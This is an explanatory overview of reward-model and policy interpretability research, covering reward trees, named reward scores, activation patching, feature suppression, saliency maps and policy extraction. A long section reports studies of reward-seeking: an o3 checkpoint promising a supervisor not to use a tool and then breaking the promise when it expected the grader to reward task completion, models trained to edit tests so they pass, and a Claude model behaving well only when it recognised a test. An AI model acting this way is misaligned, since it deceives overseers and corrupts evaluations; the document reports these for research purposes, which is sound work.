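*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared trees of about 20 leaves with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. Each reward model learned from 1,000 simulated comparisons. The table gives the median loss in performance, where 0 matches an agent that has the true reward and 1 matches a random policy.

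| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Join another aircraft in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The negative figure means the agent did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. On two of the three tasks, the trees predicted the comparisons better than the networks did but produced worse policies.

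In return for this loss, the researchers could trace a reward to the judgments behind it. One leaf, for flying below an altitude of 50, had a very low reward. They traced this reward to 30 time steps in four runs, and then to 49 comparisons between runs that visited this leaf and runs that visited its neighbour. The run that flew too low lost every comparison. They could also see that the tree made no distinctions between distances below 43.3 from the other aircraft, although the true reward favoured a distance of 20.

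These trees need inputs that already mean something, such as altitude. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) extended the idea to images by replacing each question with a small trainable filter, which sends an input left or right with some probability. The paper also tested the method on CartPole, a simple task in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The true reward required the pole to stay upright and the cart to stay on a section of track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell before the cart left the track, so the tree tested the pole's angle and made almost no use of the cart's position.

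An agent trained on this tree scored a perfect 200, so nothing in its behaviour suggested a fault. But when it started at the edge of the permitted track, its average score was 8, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. A neural-network reward trained on the same data had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could find it only by training a policy and testing it in unusual positions.

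Harder tasks make trees less useful. In the video game Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when they lose a life. The tree gave no reward for the flash after an enemy was destroyed, and agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural-network reward did the same, but they typically scored 255, compared with 95 for agents trained on the best version of the tree. That version averaged the rewards of all the leaves, so no short chain of questions led to any given reward. Even a tree with four levels of questions, trained on images of the ten digits, was hard to read.

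### Rewards with named parts

A tree that scored a language model's answers would need to branch on questions about the text. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the reward into named scores. Its model, ArmoRM, gives each answer 19 scores, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and the readability of code. It learned to do this from datasets in which people or language models had rated answers on each quality separately. A second network reads the prompt and gives each score a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

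Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.6 for safety, while B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a mathematics problem, the weights might be 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for safety, so A has the higher weighted total, 0.87 to 0.54. For a question about dangerous chemicals, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, so B has the higher total, 0.82 to 0.66.

Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

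r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This again assumes that the raters' taste for length is a mistake. On RewardBench, an early test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. In this case, using named parts did not reduce accuracy.

ArmoRM's 19 named scores come from a single layer added to a network of 8 billion parameters, so a developer can see that an answer scored highly for truthfulness but not what in the answer raised the score. The meaning of each score depends on the ratings used to train it. ArmoRM has two separate helpfulness scores, one learned from the ratings of about 200 human annotators in the United States and the other from GPT-4's ratings, because the annotators and GPT-4 followed different instructions.

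### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and look for an equivalent reward function that is easier to read. Potential shaping can make a simple reward look very complicated without changing which policies are best, as in the example of the three rooms. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do the reverse by searching for the potential that makes the reward as simple as possible.

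One measure of simplicity is the reward's average absolute value, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works however the model was built.

In the three rooms, the plain reward gives 10 points for entering the last room and nothing for the other two moves, an average size of 3.3. The strange version, with rewards of 90, −100 and −90, has an average size of 93. The search would instead choose potentials of 9 in the first room and 10 in the second, which give zero for both forward moves and −1.9 for going back, an average size of 0.6. This version penalises the one mistake an agent can make, but it no longer shows a reward for entering the last room. Jenner and Gleave accept that no single measure captures what people find clear, and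 suggest showing users several versions.

The method approximately recovered simple rewards in a grid that had been disguised with shaping. It did less well on rewards learned from simulated comparisons. In the grid, these still looked noisy after simplification, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the simplified rewards were much clearer but kept some noise. The method had cleaned up shaped versions of the true reward in that task, so the remaining noise was probably real error in what the reward model had learned.

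This approach is of little use for a chat assistant that gives one complete answer. The assistant has no intermediate steps to move reward between, so shaping can only add the same amount to the reward for every answer to a given prompt.

### Contributions inside a reward model

A reward model for language usually has the same structure as a chat model except at the end. For each token, or piece of text, it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to this list. The reward comes from the list h at the last token:

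r = w·h + b

Here w is a learned list of weights, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. Each layer makes two additions to h. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP, a small network, transforms the information at a single token. The reward therefore splits into a sum:

r = b + w·h₀ + Σ (w·attentionₗ + w·MLPₗ)

where h₀ is the list before the first layer and the sum runs over the layers l. Each term is one component's contribution.

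Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for such analyses, to apply this to ArmoRM and to Skywork-Reward, which gives a single score, on about 695 pairs of answers each. In Skywork-Reward, the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the layers. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96 percent of pairs. From these results, the models appear to score answers mainly in their final layers.

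Nadaf then used activation patching to measure how much each component affects the reward. This method replaces a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and records the change in reward. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

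These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, because patching every component for one pair takes about half an hour. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125, so the exact averages mean little. But none of the six was close to the strong positive correlation that would justify inferring a component's importance from its contribution.

For one pair in Skywork-Reward, the last MLP contributed 5.6 points, the most of any component, but patching late MLPs had almost no effect. The first MLP's contribution was unremarkable, yet patching it had an effect of 30.3 points. Nadaf attributes this mismatch to other pathways, which compensate for a late component but cannot make up for a damaged early one. This explanation fits the last MLP less well, because only a normalisation step follows it. The average gap between the answers in such pairs was 6.4 points, so an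 effect of 30 suggests that patching the first MLP disrupted the model's processing rather than simply carrying over the judgment of the worse answer.

A statement such as "the last layer added 5.6 points" may be correct arithmetic without showing that the score depends on that layer. To support an explanation of why an answer scored well, researchers have to change the component, see how the score changes, and check that the intervention leaves the model in a normal state.

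### Features in place of layers

Even a reliable ranking of layers would not tell developers whether a model rewards accuracy or flattery. A sparse autoencoder can bring them closer to an answer. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can name:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is how strongly the feature is active on a given text. Substituted into the reward formula, this means that a feature adds f × (w·d) to the reward. Nadaf calls w·d the feature's reward alignment. If a feature for bulleted lists had an alignment of 0.5 and was active at strength 3, it would add 1.5 points. Developers could calculate every feature's alignment without running the reward model on any text. But a feature's contribution has the same weakness as a layer's. Nadaf has also not yet tested the measure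 on real features.

Nadaf tested six simpler directions, each found by contrasting texts with and without some quality. Adding the direction for agreement to Skywork-Reward's activations raised the reward by about one point per unit. The directions for confidence and hedging also raised it, by 0.77 and 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, which suggests that the directions share something their names do not describe.

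*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. Unlike ArmoRM, this model learns from ordinary comparisons, without separate ratings of each quality. Someone still has to work out what the features mean. *SAFER* (2025) picked the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept those with the top rating. It then tested these features by using them to corrupt or clean preference data.

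### Removing a bias

If a few features carry a bias, developers may be able to switch them off without retraining the reward model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with formatting in *SteerRM*. They generated 500 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same words, but one had headings, bold type and lists and the other was in plain text. They chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

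Most of the candidate features were in the second to fourth layers. One of them responded to the asterisks that mark bold type, although GPT-4o-mini described it as detecting passages that highlight key features of items. A developer who relied on that description might have kept the feature as a sign of useful content.

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. Averaging their results gives:

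| Pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both have the same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer has the better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points in the last row and fell by 5.1 in the first. Some loss is to be expected, because the models had been getting some easy pairs right for the wrong reason. If style had no influence, accuracy would be roughly the same in all three rows. The gap between the first row and the last fell from 42 points to about 30, so most of style's influence remained.

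A simpler method did much worse. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the activations lowered overall accuracy from about 70 percent to between 48 and 60 percent, close to guessing for some models. Formatting and content overlap in the raw activations, so the subtraction removed both. Using features chosen for one model on another could also lower accuracy. Those chosen for Skywork-Reward raised another model's accuracy on the hardest pairs by 28 percentage points, but lowered it on the easiest from 92 to 54 percent.

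*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in addressing a different problem. Small changes in wording can reverse a reward model's preference even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers suppressed features that were unusually active on the altered texts. In one 4-billion-parameter model, this restored 44 percent of the preferences that rewording had reversed on a set of harmlessness comparisons, but accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell from 83 percent to between 58 and 60 percent. The autoencoder may have caused part of this drop because it reproduces the model's activations imperfectly.

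The researchers also trained a small correction that adds a weighted sum of all the features to the reward. It left the general test score almost unchanged and restored 95 percent of the preferences reversed by adding misleading phrases, but only 33 percent of those reversed by rewording. The correction is safer than suppressing a short list of features but harder to interpret, because it spreads small adjustments over all the features instead of removing a few that developers can identify.

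### Describing the comparisons in words

Some faults are already in the comparisons, and developers can look for them before training a reward model. Inverse constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with the judgments and looks for principles that would explain them, the reverse of having a language model judge answers by written principles. A language model proposes reasons for individual choices, and the method groups similar reasons and keeps those that best fit the data. Another language model then tries to reproduce the choices from this short list alone.

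In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) derive possible reasons for people's choices from the answers themselves. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair, have a language model describe the resulting features, and estimate how each feature relates to people's choices. They found that people on a public site for comparing chatbots tended to vote against refusals, even when the alternative was harmful. Developers who know this can correct the labels before training a reward model on them.

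A list of principles can predict people's choices without giving their reasons. If detailed answers are usually long, "prefer detail" and "prefer length" will fit the data about equally well, and a reward model trained on that data may learn either one. Developers can therefore use the list to decide what to test in the reward model, in this case by having it score answers that are long but not detailed.

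### From the reward to the policy

A policy may not do what its reward function favours most, even when people can read that function in full. In RoboCar, being at the goal earned more per step than anything else, so someone who saw only the reward tree might have expected the car to go there. In the training run that Bewley and Lecue examined, the agent learned within 50 episodes to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor. After that it explored little and largely settled for the moderate rewards it earned by facing away from the goal. The researchers could explain this only because they also had a record of which leaves the agent visited during training.

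Jenner and Gleave point out that simplifying a reward through potential shaping preserves the best policy but can make it easier or harder to find. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version that people inspected.

For language models, there is little evidence about whether correcting the reward also corrects the policy. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues measure how accurately the reward models choose between existing answers, but do not train a policy on the corrected rewards. A policy in training produces new answers and shifts towards whatever scores well, so it could learn to score well through the influence that style still has after the correction. Nadaf has proposed, but not yet run, a direct test of whether inspection can predict such failures. Researchers would leave one quality out of a reward model's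 evaluation, use the library to predict which quality a policy will neglect, and then train the policy to see whether the prediction was right.

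## What it would take to make a policy's working principle transparent

Researchers could explain RoboCar's behaviour partly because they could read its reward function. Developers of a large language model can rarely read its reward function, so they have to look for an explanation in the policy itself. To judge whether they have found one, they first need to know what question it should answer.

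### Three questions about a policy

Someone who asks why an agent acted as it did may be asking any of these:

1. Which inputs moved this action?
2. What procedure computes the policy's actions?
3. What objective does the procedure serve?

For the thermostat, all three questions have short answers. The heater came on because the reading was 68°F, the procedure is to switch on below 70°F and off otherwise, and the objective is a room near 70°F. But knowing one answer is not enough to work out the others. Someone who knew only that the temperature reading mattered would not know the threshold. And if an electrician connected the switch to an air conditioner by mistake, the rule would still switch it on below 70°F, making a cold room colder. A policy that pursued a warm room as an objective would reverse its switching once it detected the change.

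To answer the third question, we need to know what a policy would do if its usual means stopped working. Some policies may have only habits that happened to earn reward, and no objective in this sense.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that most affected an action. If such a map highlighted the coin in CoinRun, we could not tell from the map alone whether the agent was heading for the coin or jumping over it.

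### Readable policies and added explanations

Developers can build a policy that people can read, or train an opaque one and explain it afterwards. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois et al., 2021) calls a model "interpretable" only if people can read it directly, and uses "explainability" for methods that add an explanation from outside, usually after training.

Earlier work provides two tests of readability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense. A model's type does not determine whether it passes these tests. A person can work through a neural network with a few hidden units but not an enormous decision tree, and a short formula is not decomposable if its inputs are complicated engineered quantities. A language model with a billion parameters needs roughly a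 billion multiplications per token, which would take a person about 32 years at one per second.

A readable policy cannot mislead people about its procedure, because they can read the rule it actually follows. But it is hard to make such a policy good enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, reports some progress on models that are readable by design but no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace leading models. To understand leading models, people have to rely on explanations added afterwards, which can be wrong.

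### What an explanation has to get right

An added explanation must above all be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the behaviour. A surrogate policy, a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one, may choose the same actions through a different computation. The reasoning that language models write before answering has a similar weakness. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured how much this text affected the final answer, and whether a checker could reach an unambiguous answer from the text alone. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, training with verifiable rewards made answers more accurate but did not reliably improve either measure. A model may therefore write sensible steps that have little effect on its answer. Adding a reward for the two measures improved them without reducing accuracy.

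Faithfulness is a claim about causes, so researchers have to test it by intervening. If the explanation is that a component produces some behaviour, changing the component should change the behaviour as predicted. For example, some researchers hold that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. Google DeepMind point out that, if so, removing the direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone with access to the model can check.

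An intervention with no visible effect is harder to interpret, because the network may have compensated for it, as Nadaf suspected of the reward models' late layers. Because of this compensation, known as self-repair, a component can matter in normal operation even though removing it appears to change nothing.

The explanation should also predict what the policy will do in situations that were not used to construct it. To choose between two explanations, we need a case where their predictions differ. "The agent goes for the coin" and "the agent runs right" both correctly predicted what happened in every original level of CoinRun, so those levels could not distinguish them. For language models, Google DeepMind suggest looking for the smallest change to a prompt that should stop a deceptive behaviour, or writing inputs by hand that ought to fool the model if the explanation is correct.

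A copy of the network's parameters would pass all these tests, because it is perfectly faithful, responds correctly to every intervention, and predicts every action. But people learn nothing from reading it, so an explanation must also take a form they can use. Glanois and colleagues note that a good explanation for an engineer may be useless to an end user or a legislator.

Making an explanation easier to use can make it less faithful, since a shorter account leaves more out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the original's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anyone can read the descriptions, but the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful, so the researchers check important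 findings by other methods.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agent was not pursuing it, but did not show whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Distinguishing these would require a level where they lead to different actions. A behavioural test can only distinguish between explanations that someone has thought of and found a way to test against each other.

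In CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in a few training levels was a simple remedy, because running right then earned less. This remedy may fail if the policy has learned to track its grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call such tracking reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

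Suppose one coding model does what users want and another does what it predicts the grader will reward. The developers find a case where the two behave differently and correct the grader. The second model adjusts to the corrected grader, and the two models again behave identically. Adding more training cases may not help, because each new case also has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what that grader rewards will score well.

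High reward alone doesn't show that a policy is seeking reward. The policy steering the boat in CoastRunners could circle the lagoon without representing the score internally. This distinction matters most when nobody is checking the model's behavior. A model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty loses that reason when it believes that no grader is present or that the grader can't detect a lie.

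### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In a study published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, changed what the model believed the grader rewarded while leaving the task alone. The CoinRun researchers had taken a similar approach with the coin.

They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In one of their transcripts, a model followed the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. They also needed models to accept implausible claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of code. They therefore taught the beliefs by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents, in four steps:

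1. Choose two alternatives, such as building a list in Python with a single expression (a comprehension) or with a for-loop.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, and as many in which OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. The documents take the form of news articles, internal memos, training manuals and so on.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
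4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

If R is the share of answers with comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, leadership wants loops) − R(grader wants loops, leadership wants comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model favours what the grader prefers. The documents describe each party's preferences but never show a model acting on them, because the copies might imitate the behaviour they had read about.

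The second party is necessary because models infer one party's preference from another's. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. It can't make that assumption if the documents describe users as wanting the opposite.

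Before applying the method to models with unknown objectives, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right party every time, and for the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. On the other three sets of tasks it usually succeeded, but the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. That is plausible, but it also means that the method's one clear failure was on a model trained to please someone other than the grader.

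### What changed during o3's training

The main experiments used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 models, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and two directions of preference.

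The average gap in favour of the grader over 14 sets of coding tasks grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is some evidence that later checkpoints didn't simply learn the documents better, although a model that was indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it had learned the documents. The growth was clearest on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The researchers examined other explanations, such as longer reasoning giving later checkpoints more chance to recall the documents, and found none that accounted for the trend.

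Coding style is harmless, so a second version of the experiment tested honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

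| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points can understate changes near 0 or 100 percent, so the researchers generally prefer log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for comparisons. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it learned anything from the documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it had started, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the subject more salient. So whether the late checkpoint kept the promise depended heavily on what it had learned would score well, but the documents did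 not teach it to deceive.

Some of the late checkpoint's written reasoning fits this account. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, the model recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that its work is usually graded on passing tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. In a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, the early checkpoint's two copies again differed little and the late checkpoint's differed a great deal.

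Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where editing the tests was enough to pass, which both models had learned to do. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

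### How far the result reaches

The study partly answers the third question about a policy. It shows whose preference prevails when two conflict in the tasks tested, but not what procedure produces the choice. It also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. One participant in the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that o3 does not purely pursue reward, but aims to solve the task in certain coding contexts and would not seize control of its own reward if it could. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the situation, so their results are compatible with this view.

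Fine-tuning produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not check this broadly. One set of documents may also be more convincing than another. The researchers argue that this cannot explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint read the same documents, but that holds only if the difference sways early and late checkpoints equally. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and in some of them the models often failed to recall what they had learned. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

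In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), a researcher writing as vigji later repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. The code, documents and all outputs are public, unlike the o3 checkpoints.

The null result on Olmo 3 does not mean that the original finding was wrong. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a null result on a new model might reflect a poor setup. The best check is to train a version of the new model to please its grader and see whether the method detects it, as they did with gpt-oss-120b. Alternatively, Olmo 3's training may not have produced the tendency. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of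 OLMo 3* cites work that found a related effect, in which about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo remarked that it was being tested, but a model can recognise a test without acting on what the grader rewards.

One positive run and one negative run are not yet enough to show which features of training matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which could help explain why runs differ. The first question in Højmark and colleagues' *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* is whether a reward-seeking model is in fact harder to align.

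### How complete an account must be

Højmark and colleagues learned something important about o3's checkpoints without knowing how the network computes anything. Researchers disagree about whether such partial knowledge is enough. The field's most ambitious aim has been to reverse-engineer a network completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's team stopped treating that aim as its main focus, citing several obstacles. Networks represent more concepts than they have separate units, so the concepts overlap. Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations with errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models also now act over many steps and use outside tools, which leaves far more to explain than a single pass through the network. Robert Wiblin, introducing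 an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

The team instead judges an explanation by whether it helps with a specific task that has a measurable result. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, then subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8 percent of cases. This showed that the zero rate was misleading, even though the researchers understood little about how the model recognised tests. Google DeepMind caution that in such experiments it is hard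 to verify that the intervention removed awareness of the test rather than disturbing the model in some other way.

For months the team measured how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations, and learned little about whether the method was useful. When they tried it on practical tasks, they found that it was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. But classifiers built on its features mostly generalised no better than ordinary ones, contrary to the team's prediction.

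Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to fully understand network mechanisms but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigators need to know why Claude and other models have behaved in unwanted ways, including directing cyber exploits at real people and systems. Another is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so developers need ways to monitor what happens inside the network.

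Critics fear that interpretability research will stop producing understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods which study a network's internals now have to compete with simpler methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding a route to impact within ten years would rule out comparable discoveries. Another replies that most progress comes from incremental work, which can also reduce the risks of AI substantially.

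Google DeepMind accept that full reverse engineering might still succeed and do not want everyone to abandon it, but they would judge it by the same practical results. They add that a practical task can itself test understanding, as when researchers hide an objective in a model and others try to find it.

How much of a policy's computation people need to understand depends on what they need the explanation for. To find out why a model broke one promise, investigators need only the part of the computation that changed the decision, and they can check their answer by altering that part. To be sure that a model has no hidden objective, they would also have to rule one out in all the parts they hadn't examined. A complete account of the computation could in principle do that, but nobody has one for a leading model. Without it, developers have to infer what the unexamined parts do from tests like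 the one on o3, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise those too.

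## Explaining a policy from its behaviour

Many methods explain an agent from its behaviour, without examining the calculations inside its network. They change the policy's input and record how the output changes, train a simpler model to copy the policy, or select revealing moments from its play. Most of them need little more than the ability to run the policy, so researchers can apply them to very different agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining and interpreting policies. Far fewer studies have tested whether explanations help people understand an agent better.

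### Saliency maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play video games from the screen:

1. Take one frame of the game and blur a small patch of it, so that the exact position of anything there becomes uncertain.
2. Run the policy on the original frame and on the blurred one.
3. Score the patch by how far the output moved.
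4. Repeat for patches five pixels apart until they cover the frame, and colour the frame by score.

The score is

S = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where zₐ is the network's raw score for action a on the original frame, z′ₐ is its raw score on the blurred frame, and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose the raw scores for up, down and stay in Pong are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. The ball's patch then scores ½ × (1.0² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.6. An empty corner that changes nothing when blurred scores 0.

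Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained some agents on frames with a few extra pixels that indicated an expert's next move, and others on frames where those pixels were random. Both kinds of agent played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them by highlighting the extra pixels for the agents that relied on them. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 35.5 percent said the agent trained with random pixels had the more robust strategy. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1 percent did. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the gain.

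A saliency map is harder to interpret when nobody already knows what the agent relies on. One Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. That is plausible, but the map shows only which pixels mattered. A direct test would be to make the opponent less predictable and see whether the shot still worked.

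Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers seldom ran tests of this kind. The 11 papers they reviewed used saliency maps to support 46 claims about agents, and gave further experimental evidence for only three. They then tested three such claims themselves in versions of the games where they could move objects.

Atrey and colleagues found evidence against the best-known claim drawn from saliency maps, that agents playing Breakout learn to aim for tunnels. Strong agents knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If agents aim for tunnels, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. But when the researchers mirrored the wall, the highlighted patch did not move with the tunnel, and it still did not move when they mirrored the ball and paddle too.

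In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts but barely changed the score's brightness. The third claim was that enemies light up as they approach the player. They appear to do so to someone watching, but measurements showed no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness, even when the researchers moved enemies closer.

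The Breakout saliency map may have been right about each frame, but it was a mistake to interpret the bright patch as a response to the tunnel, because the patch depended on its position on the screen. The Amidar result is worse for the method, because the brightness did not track how much the agent's play depended on the score. Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or masking pixels produces images that the game could never show, and the network's response to such images may mean little. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by changing the game.

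### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Researchers can also study a surrogate, or simpler copy, in the policy's place. The best-known method for making one is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It starts from a trained network and produces a decision tree:

1. Let the network play, and record each state it reaches and the action it takes.
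2. Train a decision tree to predict the action from the state.
3. Let the tree play. Record the states that it reaches, and label each one with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add these to the data, train a new tree, and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation that the network never gets into, where the original recordings are no help. VIPER also gives more weight to the states where mistakes are expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the same total when the first action is the network's own choice. Each state then enters the training data with a probability proportional to

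V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst possible action. If the three actions in a state are worth 10, 9.8 and 9.5, the weight is 0.5. If they are worth 10, 9 and 0, the weight is 10, so the tree sees that state 20 times as often.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
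| Make a simulated two-legged cheetah run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

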